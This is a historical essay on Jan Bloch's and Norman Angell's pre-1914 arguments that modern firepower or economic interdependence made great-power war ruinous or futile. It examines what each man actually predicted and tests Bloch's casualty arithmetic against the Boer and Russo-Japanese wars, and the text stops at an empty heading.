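# Pre-1914 predictions that firepower or economic interdependence would prevent great-power war

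## Europe's long peace and its two best-known forecasters

In the decades before the First World War, some writers argued that war between Europe's great powers had become ruinous, pointless, or both. People still quote two of them, Jan Bloch and Norman Angell. Bloch (1836-1902), a banker and railway financier in Warsaw, argued in the 1890s that modern rifles and artillery had made attack so deadly that a great war would settle into stalemate and end in bankruptcy and revolution. Angell (1872-1967), an English newspaper manager in Paris, argued from 1909 onwards that trade and finance tied countries together so closely that a conqueror could gain nothing. Later writers have often claimed that both men said the war of 1914 could not happen, which simplifies what they wrote. People now apply both arguments to artificial intelligence. Some expect its destructive power to make governments and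 developers hold back, and some expect economic integration to keep the peace.

A great power was a state whose military strength the others had to take into account. Europe had six in 1914: Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and, more weakly, Italy. The last war in Europe between any of them was the Franco-German War of 1870-71, after which the new German Empire annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France. Forty-three years of peace followed. But in the two decades before, as Kronenbitter (2019) recounts in *Alliance System 1914*, great powers had fought one another in the Crimean War of the 1850s and again in 1859, 1866 and 1870.

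Europe's great powers still fought wars in this period. Russia fought the Ottoman Empire in 1877-78 and Japan in 1904-05, Britain fought the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, and Italy attacked the Ottoman possessions in North Africa in 1911. But a forty-year-old European in 1914 had never lived through a war between two of the continent's great powers, despite several severe crises.

### Two blocs and their armies

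By 1907 the six powers were divided into two camps. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a secret treaty in October 1879, promising to help each other against a Russian attack. Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance in May 1882, chiefly to gain support against France. On the other side, the French and Russian general staffs signed a military convention in August 1892, and the two governments turned it into an alliance in January 1894. Britain's agreement with France of April 1904, the Entente Cordiale, settled colonial disputes over Morocco and Egypt, and its convention with Russia of August 1907 dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Contemporaries called these three powers the Triple Entente, though neither agreement obliged Britain to fight.

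The alliance treaties were defensive on paper, but they meant that a quarrel between two powers could draw in four or five. Kronenbitter thinks governments' doubts about whether their allies would support them were more dangerous than the rigidity of the blocs, which historians used to blame for the war. In his view, these doubts made governments anxious to prove their own loyalty and ready to take risks in a crisis.

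The powers backed their treaties with very large armies. Every European great power except Britain conscripted its young men, typically for two or three years, and then kept them in a reserve for many more. A government could therefore maintain a moderate-sized army in peacetime and multiply it within weeks by mobilising, which meant recalling the reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail. Under the Franco-Russian convention, France was to field 1,300,000 men against Germany, and Russia 700,000 or 800,000, and both were to mobilise at once on news that any member of the Triple Alliance had done so. British officers, by contrast, secretly discussed sending 100,000 to 120,000 men to France. Continental armies needed railways, grain, horses and credit on a scale that no government had ever had to provide, which is partly why a railway financier could offer useful analysis of them.

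### The first age of globalisation

Trade and lending across borders also grew rapidly in these decades. By many measures, the world economy did not become as integrated again until the 1980s, the economics writer Duncan Weldon notes in *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, his Engelsberg Ideas review of a book by the historian William Mulligan. Historians still dispute the totals for trade, but the growth of transport is easier to count. The world had about 125,000 miles of railway track in 1870, over 400,000 in 1900 and more than 620,000 in 1913. A steamship took two weeks to cross the Atlantic in the mid-1840s and about one week by the 1880s. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, shortened the voyage between Europe and Asia by some 4,000 miles.

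Money moved as easily as goods, in large part because of the gold standard. A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Exchange rates between the pound, the franc and the mark therefore hardly changed, and an investor in London or Paris could buy a foreign bond with little fear of being repaid in money that had lost value. After its defeat in the Crimean War, Russia raised huge loans in Western Europe to pay for railways and industry, and Bloch made his fortune from that programme. Politics could also affect lending. In 1887 the German government barred new Russian state loans from its markets, and Russia turned to French lenders several years before it became France's ally.

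Many of these ties crossed the line between the blocs. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on coal from Silesia, and six German-owned factories in Russia produced 80 per cent of the country's chemicals. Trade, lending and investment amount to economic interdependence when each country would lose by breaking them off. If Berlin could have replaced British coal overnight at the same price, the coal trade would have given Germany no reason to avoid a quarrel with Britain.

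Economic interdependence raises the opportunity cost of war, which is the trade, credit and growth that a state gives up by fighting. This cost comes on top of the money spent on soldiers and shells, and it rises as a country sells, borrows and invests more abroad. Most of the argument over Angell is about whether a higher cost makes governments less willing to fight.

### Commerce as a cause of peace

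The idea that trade brings peace was already old when Angell took it up. Montesquieu, in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, the twentieth book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), wrote that the natural effect of commerce is "to incline to peace". Two nations that trade become dependent on each other, he argued, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Richard Cobden, the British politician who led the campaign against the Corn Laws (the tariffs on imported grain), turned this idea into a programme. With the tariffs and the colonial monopoly gone, he wrote in a passage reprinted in *A Cobden Digest on Free Trade*, Britain had "thrown away the sceptre of force", and in the fourteen years since then its commerce had grown by more than in the previous thousand. He also held that armies and markets were substitutes, so that more military spending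 meant less trade. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), noted that countries import what would cost them more to make at home. He concluded that commerce was making war obsolete, because it multiplied the number of people with a personal interest in peace. Cobden and Mill were describing a tendency they saw in Britain, and their case depended on people with an interest in peace having some influence over their governments.

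### Weapons too terrible to use

A second tradition hoped that weapons would become too destructive for nations to go to war. Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, corresponded for years with the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, whose novel *Lay Down Your Arms* was among the best-known anti-war books of the time. The two met in Zurich after a peace congress in Berne in 1892. According to Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, Alfred Nobel is said to have remarked there that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because civilised nations would surely recoil and dismiss their troops on the day when two army corps could annihilate each other in one second. The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* gives nearly the same words as part of a letter, so the occasion is uncertain, though the belief fits his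 other letters to her. Nobel also helped to make weapons, and in 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a powerful and almost smokeless powder. Smokeless powder became one of the foundations of Bloch's case.

Novelists and poets also imagined that deadlier weapons would end war. In Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), war disappears after the discovery of "vril", a force so deadly that a child can destroy an army with the touch of a finger. Rudyard Kipling wrote to the London editor W. T. Stead that, to end war, he relied on the invention of a machine that would unfailingly kill half the combatants in every battle. Stead mentioned both examples in the conversations with Bloch that open Bloch's *Is War Now Impossible?*, the English edition of 1899. Hiram Maxim (1909), the inventor of the Maxim machine gun, predicted in *Pearson's Weekly* that flying would put an end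 to war within ten years.

Bloch agreed with Stead that deadlier weapons would end war, but added that there would be terrible bloodshed until mankind had learned what those weapons could do. Nobel had imagined two armies able to wipe each other out at will, whereas Bloch described armies unable to reach each other, because whoever left a trench to attack would die on the way. This is now called defensive advantage, meaning that weapons and tactics make holding ground much easier than taking it. Bloch cited an estimate that a successful attack on a prepared position would need eight attackers for every defender.

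### Jan Bloch and the Hague Conference

Bloch was openly an outsider in military affairs. He came from a poor Jewish family in Radom, in Russian-ruled Poland, and went to work in Warsaw at fourteen. Janiak-Jasińska (2017), in *Bloch, Jan Gotlib*, traces his rise from office boy and bank clerk to contractor on the St Petersburg-Warsaw railway, bank owner and, from 1873 to 1885, president of the Warsaw Stock Exchange. He converted to Calvinism and later to Catholicism, and wrote long statistical works on railways, state finance and farming. He found his subject in the Russo-Turkish War of 1877-78, when he organised rail transport and provisions for the Russian troops. According to Eurozine's *Overcoming war*, he became convinced that the army did not understand even the most basic effects of industry on warfare.

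Bloch spent much of the following years reading military literature, questioning officers in several countries and paying for his own firing trials. He published the results as a serial in a Warsaw periodical in 1893 and 1894, then as a book, *The Future of War*, in St Petersburg in 1898. German and French editions followed. The book ran to six volumes and well over 3,000 pages. The first three volumes covered weapons, land warfare and naval warfare, the fourth covered economics, and the fifth covered politics and the effects of war on soldiers and civilians. Most English readers knew only the last volume, a summary of the conclusions, which Stead published in 1899 as *Is War Now Impossible?* Stead freely admitted that he had chosen this title himself, and it has influenced Bloch's reputation in English ever since.

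On 24 August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II astonished the other governments by calling for an international conference on armaments. Bloch probably influenced the decision, since the Tsar knew his book, though Eurozine goes further and treats his influence as beyond question. Austria-Hungary and Germany had also recently acquired expensive quick-firing artillery, and *A Carnival of Destruction* (2011) suggests that Russia wanted to keep such guns out of use as well as sincerely wishing to limit the arms race. The conference met at The Hague from May to July 1899. Bloch attended as an observer and lobbied the delegates together with Suttner. Most governments had no interest in limiting arms, and the conference restricted only weapons that armies had used little or not at all. It also created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which still sits in The Hague.

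Soldiers were divided about Bloch and his book. Bloch told Stead that the Tsar had sent it to the War Ministry and that a council of experts there had found some mistakes but recommended it to all staff officers. The Russian military press first ignored the work and then dismissed him as an upstart and a converted Jew. The British civilian press was kinder. The Spectator, reviewing the English edition on 11 November 1899, a month into the Boer War, saw no reason to doubt the claim that the rifle of the near future would be forty times as effective as the French rifle of 1870. Bloch was nominated for the first Nobel Peace Prize in 1901 and died in January 1902, a few months before his Museum of War and Peace opened in Lucerne.

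### Norman Angell and *The Great Illusion*

Angell reached a much larger public, and did so faster. Ralph Norman Angell Lane grew up in comfortable circumstances in Lincolnshire, left for America at seventeen and spent seven years there, working as a ranch hand, mail carrier and newspaper reporter, among other jobs. From 1905 he ran the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*, then the most popular British newspaper. He had seen patriotic fury take hold of crowds in three countries, over the Spanish-American War, the Dreyfus affair in France and the Boer War, and he thought that people who cheered for conquest had miscalculated what it would gain them.

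In 1909 he paid to print a pamphlet on the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, *Europe's Optical Illusion*, under the name Norman Angell. An enlarged version came out in 1910 as *The Great Illusion*, and German and Swedish translations appeared within the year. According to the biography on the Nobel Prize's *Sir Norman Angell* page, it sold over two million copies in twenty-five languages. Most of these sold before the war, and the doctrine became known as "Norman Angellism". The press notices printed in a later copy of the book include a glowing one from the *Daily Mail*, a paper he had ties to.

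Angell also won powerful supporters. Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, explains that British conservatives liked his argument that a German invader that seized the gold in the Bank of England would lose far more than it gained, because the financial system on which Germany also relied would collapse. They hoped that Germans who were building a fleet would take note. The industrialist Sir Richard Garton set up a foundation to promote Angell's ideas, with the support of the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and of Viscount Esher, a member of the Committee of Imperial Defence. Angell left the newspaper in 1912 to write and lecture full time. To keep such backers, he insisted that he would not cut the defence budget "by a single sovereign" until every country had accepted his thesis. Yet he also argued that territory brings no wealth to the state that acquires it, which implies, as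 Ceadel points out, that a state loses nothing by giving territory up. Angell never settled whether Britain should defend itself.

By 1912 Angell was already answering critics who thought he had said the danger of war was over. He opened *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912) with one such charge, from a speaker who pointed to the fighting that had just broken out in south-eastern Europe. According to the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, this misreading is still widespread, and Angell actually claimed that war was irrational and rested on naive but common beliefs. When the larger war threatened in the summer of 1914, he campaigned for eight days to keep Britain neutral, and failed on 4 August. He later became a Labour MP and won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1933.

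## What was predicted: impossible, ruinous, futile or unlikely

People who repeat that Bloch and Angell thought war could not happen are usually merging four different claims about a war between great powers:

- Neither side could win it on the battlefield.
- It would ruin every country that fought, including the winner.
- The winner could not profit from its victory.
- It would not happen.

Only the claim that war was unlikely was a prediction that peace would hold. The other three claims described what a war would be like if one started, and could all have been true on the day it broke out.

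Ruinous spending or a lack of profit from victory is each enough to support what may be called the futility claim, that a war would leave even the winner worse off than peace. If the spending is high enough, no conquest can make up for it. If victory brings in nothing, even a short and cheap war is a loss. Deadlock on the battlefield is not enough by itself, because two armies might fail to beat each other and their governments might settle after a month. The forecast of peace goes further than the futility claim by adding that governments will not fight, because war is futile or ruinous.

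### What Bloch meant by "impossible"

Stead called the conversations that open the 1899 edition a "free rendering" of talks in St Petersburg and London, so some of the wording is probably his. Convinced that Bloch's thesis was that there was no war to come, he wrote in his opening note that the original title, *The Future of War*, was a mistake and that his own fitted the contents better. Stead's *Has War Become Impossible?*, also a conversation with Bloch, appeared the same year in his magazine, the *Review of Reviews*. Bloch's *The Future of War in its Technical Economic and Political Relations* (1900), published in Toronto, went back to Bloch's title and used Stead's question as the subtitle.

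Bloch himself says repeatedly in the conversations that war has become impossible, and he explains which wars he has in mind. When Stead objected that Spain and the United States had just fought a war, as had Turkey and Greece, Bloch answered that he meant a war between France and Germany over Alsace-Lorraine, or one between the Triple Alliance and the Franco-Russian alliance. He excluded "frontier brawls" and colonial expeditions. He said that he was dealing with material things that could be measured, and that the great war was impossible for military, economic and political reasons, not because conscience would forbid it.

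Bloch had just told Stead flatly that there would be no war in the future, since war now meant suicide. Stead pointed out the weakness in this by asking whether the whole argument, with its trenches and casualty figures, did not assume that people would go to war. Bloch agreed that it did, and he did not deny that nations could plunge themselves and their neighbours into a series of catastrophes. But he held that a modern state could not defeat its adversary by force of arms, or fight at all without destroying its own resources and breaking up its society, even if it won. War had therefore become impossible "except at the price of suicide", which he said was perhaps a more accurate way of stating his thesis.

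On this evidence, Bloch used "impossible" as shorthand for deadlock and ruin together. Herrmann's *The Great War* (2016), an essay in Bloch's memory, opens with the qualified sentence. Stead's title encouraged the shorter, more startling version.

Bloch also accepted the futility claim, but on the ground that nothing Russia could win by force, in Europe or in Asia, would make up for the sacrifices of even a victorious war, as he told Stead. He never argued that victory itself brings in nothing. A few pages later, explaining why Russia had no need of a battle fleet, he remarked that a victorious Russia would use the indemnity it imposed on the beaten enemy to pay for its lost ships. That is hard to reconcile with his view that neither side could win. Angell later devoted a chapter to the futility of indemnities.

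Bloch was inconsistent about whether war would come. He told Stead that the great war could not be waged at all, "for no nation willingly commits suicide", which is a forecast of peace. But he also said that the war, if it came, would begin after the harvest, and that a sudden rush by any country to buy grain would be a sign of danger, which implies that he thought war was possible.

Bloch's own preface is gloomier than the conversation Stead reported. He wrote that everyone could see how ruinous war had become, but that this was "no sufficient guarantee" against war breaking out suddenly, even against the wishes of those who took part. He was confident only that governments and peoples would find other ways to settle their quarrels once they recognised that war could no longer do so. He did not say when that would be.

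Some Polish scholars use a weaker word than "impossible" for Bloch's forecast. *John Bloch's The Future of War* (Pieczewski 2016) follows Grzegorz Babiak in reading Bloch as coming to think war improbable and writing partly to appeal to statesmen. Even this weaker forecast turned out badly, but the reading fits Bloch's conduct. He would hardly have spent the summer of 1899 lobbying delegates at The Hague if he had been certain of peace. He was still pressing the point in a Warsaw newspaper in 1901, writing that a war started by Germany would equal suicide, since it would take the daily bread from millions of people while an army of a million men cost 20 million marks a day.

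### Angell and the meaning of the illusion

Angell's position is easier to establish because he restated it often. In the preface to the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion*, he wrote that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Later in the book, he wrote that general ignorance on the subject made war "extremely likely". Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, quotes a letter of 8 March 1913 in which Angell also described a war between Britain and Germany as "extremely likely".

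He argued that a conqueror could not profit from victory, whether by plundering property or leaving it alone. He did not argue that armies would be unable to defeat each other. In a note he praised Bloch's learning and statistics and said that they covered different ground from his own work. He also did not say that war must ruin everyone, because he thought the worst damage to the victor came from trying to seize the loser's wealth, which a sensible victor could avoid doing.

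Critics took Norman Angell to mean that war was impossible or unlikely. After the Balkan states attacked Turkey in October 1912, Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, said in Sheffield that people who professed to know had sometimes called the danger of war an illusion, and that war had now come. The *Review of Reviews*, in which Stead had asked whether war was now impossible, published an article headed "The Debacle of Norman Angell", which accused Angell of lulling the citizens of great countries into false security. Angell replied that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". In a footnote he complained that a Cabinet minister could not distinguish the folly of a thing from its possibility.

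After the war began, Angell was still denying that he had called war impossible. In May 1915 the *New York Times* wrote that he had tried to prove this and that events had shown his error. According to Wyne, Angell replied two days later that wars had been going on almost continuously while he wrote, so books arguing that war was impossible would have been "just silly rubbish".

Angell was partly to blame for being misread. His biographer, Martin Ceadel, wrote in *The founding text of International Relations?* (2010) that many readers took Angell's claim about finance to mean that aggression was impossible as well as useless. In a passage that Wyne quotes, Ceadel blamed this on "loose and alarmist language", which let people suppose that the illusion in the book's title was the likelihood of war.

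The text supports Ceadel. Angell often used the word "impossible", but he applied it to one nation seizing another's wealth or trade by force, and he called a chapter "The Impossibility of Confiscation". Someone who read the book quickly, or knew it from reviews, could easily think he meant that war itself was impossible.

Angell was also more hopeful than his later protests suggest. He thought that European opinion about war might change within a generation, or even half of one, and compared this to the decline of religious persecution. In 1680 the Spanish court could watch the burning of heretics in Madrid as a public festival. Within a hundred years, he argued, such a scene had become unthinkable, even though news and books travelled slowly. Newspapers and the telegraph would now change opinion much faster. He was in effect predicting that wars would stop when enough people understood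 that they did not pay, though in 1913 he did not believe that enough people did.

One remark, if genuine, would count against this reading. Wyne repeats the journalist Jacob Heilbrunn's claim that Angell announced in 1914, "There will never be another war between European powers", but cites no original source. The remark contradicts the letter of March 1913, the preface of October 1913 and the reply of May 1915, and is hard to reconcile with his campaign for British neutrality in the summer of 1914. He may have said something careless in a speech or an interview. But unless someone finds the source, a second-hand quotation is weak evidence of what he believed against so many first-hand statements.

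### Those who did say that war would not come

Other writers of the time did make the prediction. David Starr Jordan, an American biologist and the first president of Stanford University, wrote in *War and Waste* (1913) that the ever-threatening great European war would never come, because bankers would not find the money for it and industry could not keep it going. H. N. Brailsford, a British socialist journalist, wrote in *The War of Steel and Gold* (1914) that he expected no more wars among the six great powers. He thought that Europe's national frontiers were settled for good and that the powers now competed for places to invest abroad. His sentence predicting no more wars is close to the one Heilbrunn attributes to Angell, though that does not show that anyone confused the two men.

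Both forecasts were plausible at the time. By 1913 the great powers had gone through two crises over Morocco and two Balkan wars without fighting one another, and it was reasonable to see a pattern. Jordan at least described how peace would be kept, by bankers refusing to lend. His argument therefore required that bankers would lose by a war and also that they could stop one, either by withholding money that a government could not raise in any other way or by persuading ministers not to fight.

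### From "futile" to "will not happen"

Any argument that predicts peace from war's bad consequences has the same gap. Whether war happens depends on what particular people decide, so its futility will prevent it only if the people who can start a war know that it is futile, believe it when they have to decide, and are able to act on that belief. Angell's critics and friends pointed out most of this before 1914, as did Bloch in places.

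Governments did not necessarily know what war would do to their economies. Bloch told Stead he could remember only one recent attempt by a European government to work out the economic consequences of war. The French minister Burdeau appointed a committee of economists to find out how the population would get its bread from day to day, but the military authorities objected and the inquiry stopped. Bloch also admitted that nations seldom count the cost of a war beforehand. By his figures, the United States could have bought the freedom of all its slaves for £160 million but instead fought a civil war that cost it £1,000 million.

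Even people who know the facts may not conclude that war is impossible or unprofitable. Bloch said that officers in several countries broadly accepted his account of modern weapons but did not agree that war had become impossible, and he thought it too much to expect that they would, given their profession. Robert Blatchford, a socialist journalist who had warned of a German attack on Britain, told Angell that he might be right that war was unprofitable, but that to prevent one, the "war lords and diplomatists and financiers and workers of Europe" would have to believe it. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, similarly said at a banquet in May 1910 that however true Angell's book might be, it could not move nations until they were convinced of it.

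Angell agreed with Blatchford that war continued because people held a false belief, but he thought it perverse to conclude that trying to correct the belief was futile. To Angell, the belief's role in causing war was a reason to correct it. This is a sound defence of writing the book, but it does not show that the belief would be corrected in time.

A reviewer in *The Spectator* raised a harder objection, agreeing with Angell's economics but still expecting wars because men whose blood was up would fight "for a word or a sign". Angell answered with a story. John mistakes a man coming down the road for his old enemy James and thinks of murder. When the man comes closer, John sees that it is only his harmless neighbour Peter, and his anger goes, although his nature has not changed. Angell meant that passion drives people to act, but their beliefs determine whom they act against. His argument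 works well for quarrels that rest on a mistake about the facts, but less well when two governments want the same thing and both know it.

Leaders who accepted Angell's argument might still be unable to act on it. A French parliamentary leader told Angell that he was already convinced but helpless, because if he adopted the doctrine before his party was ready, he would lose the leadership to somebody less open to new ideas. Angell concluded that one had to convert the public first, and he thought this held for every civilised government, "parliamentary or not". That is doubtful for Russia or Austria-Hungary, where a few men around the monarch could take the decision. Their beliefs mattered more than the public's, and a popular book was a less promising way to reach them. A convinced government also has to reckon with neighbours who may not be convinced. Angell saw this worry in ordinary voters,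 who took a call for peace as a request to leave their country undefended.

The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore disproved Jordan's and Brailsford's forecasts, and those that Bloch sometimes made. It did not settle whether war had become indecisive, ruinous or unprofitable, because that depended on the fighting and the peace that followed.

Angell himself once assumed that something would not happen because it would be futile, though this concerned the peace settlement. In *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), he said he had often warned that Europe was drifting towards self-destruction, but admitted he had not expected the victors to wreck Germany's economic life as they had under the Treaty of Versailles. He had thought elementary self-interest would stop them, because their own countries were bound to suffer from it.

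## Bloch's military argument: firepower favours the defender

Bloch's claim that one great power could no longer beat another on the battlefield began with the infantry rifle. Firearms had changed slowly for centuries, then very fast from the Franco-German War onwards. Bloch argued that these improvements helped the defender far more than the attacker, since only the attacker had to leave cover.

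### From the magazine rifle to the uncrossable belt

A soldier with a magazine rifle can fire half a dozen shots before reloading. Bloch told Stead that the ordinary soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Newer rifles also fired smaller, lighter bullets, so each man could carry more of them. A Russian infantryman took 84 cartridges into action in 1877 and 170 twenty years later. Bloch expected him to carry 575 once armies adopted a rifle with a 3-millimetre bore, though no army ever did.

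The new bullets flew faster and so followed a flatter path. In 1870 a soldier had to aim high to hit a distant target, and his bullet passed over anyone standing in between. Bloch calculated that a Chassepot, the French rifle of that war, endangered a standing man for only 35 yards of a 650-yard shot. A bullet from the newer Mannlicher rifle stayed low enough to hit him anywhere along 750 yards. A defender no longer had to judge the distance correctly, and if he missed one attacker he might hit another further back.

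Smoke from the old black powder gave away the position of anyone who fired and, after a few volleys, hid the two sides from each other. With smokeless powder, a concealed rifleman could watch the attackers without being seen. The sound would not help them much, since according to Bloch nobody could hear a rifle shot from more than about 900 yards away. Soldiers on the march would see their comrades fall without knowing where the bullets came from.

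Artillery had improved even more than rifles. A shell of 1870 burst into 19 to 30 pieces, and a shell of the 1890s into 240. Shrapnel, which showers troops with bullets from the air, scattered 340 missiles, up from 37. Armies were also introducing quick-firing guns, whose barrels recoiled on their carriages and slid back into place, so the crew did not have to aim again after each shot. Using figures from the Prussian general Rohne, Bloch estimated that 10,000 men advancing in loose order would come under 1,450 rounds in their first 2,200 yards. These would throw out 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit someone.

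Bloch thought that men under such fire would dig, and that a soldier would need his spade as much as his rifle. A defender in a trench showed only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height. He could block the ground in front with beams, pits and networks of wire, which attackers would have to clear where they were most exposed. The attackers would also have to dig, moving forward from one ditch to the next, so a battle would last for days. If they took a trench, the defenders would fall back to another and hold it until reinforcements came.

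Bloch read Stead a description of the battle that would follow. Line after line advances and half the men fall, but a belt a thousand paces wide still separates the armies, under fire so heavy that nobody can survive in it. Commanders could not march round the belt, because the great powers had fortified their frontiers and would defend them with armies of millions. Bloch predicted that commanders would give up attacking after one or two such slaughters. The armies would then watch each other in "a kind of stalemate" until hunger or bankruptcy ended the war.

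### The arithmetic behind the claim

Bloch supported this account with numbers, many of them from officers' peacetime calculations. The eight-to-one estimate came from French statisticians. They calculated that for 100 attackers to reach a position held by 100 defenders, 800 would have to set out, which means each defender would disable seven attackers on the way. For 100 to get within about 35 yards, 637 would have to set out.

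An example that Bloch gave Stead implies about half as many. He said that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 out of 400 attackers while they crossed a fire zone 300 yards wide. He did not state a rate of fire or a hit rate. If the attackers cross in three minutes, a walking pace, and each defender fires ten shots a minute, the defenders fire 3,000 shots, and 11 per cent must hit to produce Bloch's result. The table varies these assumptions and treats each hit as one attacker out of action.

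| Case | Shots fired | Hit rate | Attackers hit | Attackers who arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch's result | 3,000 | 11% | 336 | 64 |
| Best rate in earlier wars | 3,000 | 12% | 353 | 47 |
| Moderate shooting | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 340 |
| Worst rate in earlier wars | 3,000 | 0.6% | 18 | 382 |
| Moderate shooting, with wire that holds the attackers for ten more minutes | 13,000 | 2% | 260 | 140 |

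The best and worst rates come from Bloch's own book, where he reports that armies in the century's wars fired between 8½ and 164 shots for every man they disabled. His example therefore requires soldiers under attack to shoot almost as well as in the best of those cases. If 2 per cent of shots hit, 340 attackers reach the trench and outnumber the defenders by more than three to one. Bloch knew that critics expected frightened men to miss, and he replied that a defender could rest his rifle on the edge of the trench, hold it level and kill anyone within 660 yards without aiming. That might keep the hit rate from falling very low, but it hardly explains a rate as high as 11 per cent.

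The last row of the table suggests that Bloch could be right about trenches but too confident about rifles. If wire holds the attackers up for ten minutes, even moderate shooting cripples the attack. A machine gun firing 450 rounds a minute would fire as many rounds as 45 of his riflemen. Bloch paid it little attention, however, and told Stead that the magazine rifle, not the Maxim gun, had decided the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898. But if the attackers' artillery can keep the defenders' heads down for those three minutes, nearly everyone gets across. The result depends on time and on the attackers' artillery at least as much as on the quality of the defenders' rifles.

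Bloch's most striking figure for artillery was misleading in the form he gave it to Stead. He said that the French artillery was at least 116 times deadlier than the batteries of 1870. When Stead asked how, Bloch explained that its fire was five times as deadly and two or three times as fast, so that a battery was 12 to 15 times as powerful. He explained the rest in a later chapter, where he took each French gun to be 20 times as effective as in 1870 and multiplied this by the growth in the number of guns, from 780 to 4,512. The figure of 116 therefore describes the whole French artillery, which had almost six times as many guns, rather than a single battery.

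Bloch then tried to forecast losses from the gain in firepower. Artillery had put 9 per cent of the men engaged out of action in 1870, and multiplying that by the twentyfold gain gives 180 per cent. Bloch conceded that this was absurd, but he took it to mean that states now had enough guns to destroy armies larger than any they could field. A simpler explanation is that he had left out how soldiers respond to heavier fire, though he said himself that they spread out, take cover and dig.

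Bloch used an index by a small-arms specialist named Gebler, which rated the French and German rifles of the day at more than four times a German rifle of 1871. His comparison from a recent battlefield showed a smaller difference. In the Chilean civil war of 1891, each company with modern rifles disabled 82 of the enemy and each company with old rifles disabled 34, a ratio of 2.4.

### The soldiers' objections

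Mikhail Dragomirov, a veteran Russian general, believed that the bayonet would still decide battles in the end. Bloch replied that cold steel had caused only 1 per cent of German deaths in 1870-71, and he doubted that the two sides would ever get within a hundred yards of each other. His casualty figure does not fully refute Dragomirov, because a bayonet charge can succeed by making defenders flee before it reaches them.

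The Spectator found Bloch's military case impressive but thought he underrated night attacks, when defenders cannot see to aim. Bloch did discuss a plan by the Prussian general Janson in which small parties would go forward and dig in overnight, and the main force would storm the position from their trenches the next day. He doubted that it would work, since most of the men would still be without cover at dawn.

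Bloch put his case to British officers in June 1901 at the Royal United Service Institution, a military discussion society in London, in a paper so long that discussing it took two more meetings. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, he cited the siege of Ladysmith in South Africa, where four months of bombardment had killed and wounded no more than 250 people behind British entrenchments. Colonel Downing of the Royal Artillery answered that guns supported an attack by keeping down the defenders' fire, and did not have to cause losses to do so. Major General Maurice, who chaired the meeting, added that shutting men up "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them. Their objection was much better than Dragomirov's because it concerned the few minutes in which attackers have to cross the fire zone, and the low losses at Ladysmith do not refute it.

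Other critics thought that Bloch made too much of casualties. *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, summarised an article that blamed him for British soldiers' habit of taking cover and avoiding losses in South Africa, which it said had kept them from winning a decisive victory. The writer held that a battle tests an army's capacity to bear losses. This argument has some merit, because an attack fails when the survivors stop advancing, which may happen long before most of them are hit. However brave the attackers are, though, defensive fire still reduces the number who reach the enemy.

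### Lessons from South Africa and Manchuria

The Boer War set British regulars against farmers with modern Mauser rifles. In the first weeks the British stormed Boer positions near Glencoe and at Elandslaagte, and The Spectator invited readers to compare these battles with Bloch's eight-to-one ratio. At Elandslaagte, about 3,500 British troops beat about 1,000 Boers. In December 1899, at Colenso, Boers in trenches along a river beat off a British attack. The British lost about 1,100 men and the Boers fewer than fifty.

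Many people in Britain concluded that the defender now had the advantage. SciPer's *The Topic of the Month. The War in South Africa*, an entry in an index of Victorian periodicals, summarises an editorial in Stead's *Review of Reviews* as saying that the war had confirmed many of Bloch's conclusions. Stead was hardly neutral, but others agreed. Arthur Conan Doyle, in a passage reprinted as The Victorian Web's *Need for a civilian army*, wrote that modern weapons made every brave man with a rifle a formidable soldier. An anonymous military critic in The Spectator (1901) was impressed by what an almost untrained people in arms could do in defence.

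The battle of Spion Kop in January 1900 showed the value and the limits of night attack. British troops climbed the hill in the dark and took the summit with few losses. But they could dig only a shallow trench in the rocky ground, and after daybreak Boer rifles and guns inflicted most of the day's roughly 1,500 British casualties. The British withdrew the next night. In his London paper, Bloch contrasted Spion Kop with the battle of Paardeberg a month later, where Boers in well-made trenches lost only 179 men.

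About 4,000 Boers surrendered at Paardeberg because the British had surrounded them. British cavalry had also ridden round the Boer lines to relieve the town of Kimberley. Bloch answered that nobody could get round the enemy like this in Europe, where fortifications ran along all the frontiers. This was reasonable, but it narrowed his claim. Firepower could stop a frontal attack almost anywhere, but it would produce a stalemate only where the attacker had no way round.

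In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05, both armies had machine guns, trenches and barbed wire. Captain Nash, a British artillery officer, exaggerated when he wrote in 1906 that Japanese frontal attacks had been strikingly successful and that the offensive had "always succeeded". Japan's first general assault on the Russian fortress of Port Arthur, in August 1904, failed with the loss of about 16,000 men. The fortress held out until January 1905, and nearly 60,000 Japanese were killed or wounded in the whole siege. At Mukden, early in 1905, the Japanese attacked a somewhat larger Russian army and forced it to retreat, partly by sending an army round its right flank. They lost about 75,000 men in the battle.

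Mukden is strong evidence against eight to one as a rule for whole armies. It is weaker evidence that a war between great powers would end quickly, since the Japanese were too exhausted to destroy the army they had beaten. Soldiers and historians have drawn opposite lessons from the war. General Sir Ian Hamilton, who watched it from the Japanese side, was impressed by heavy guns and became convinced that attacks could win. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart, also quoted in History Today, thought in retrospect that the war had foreshadowed the trenches of 1914-18, because much larger armies in a smaller space were bound to fill the whole frontier. Hamilton was right that a determined attacker could take a trench, but Liddell Hart's view was the better guide to a war in France, where there would be no open flank.

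### Bloch's forecast against the war of 1914-18

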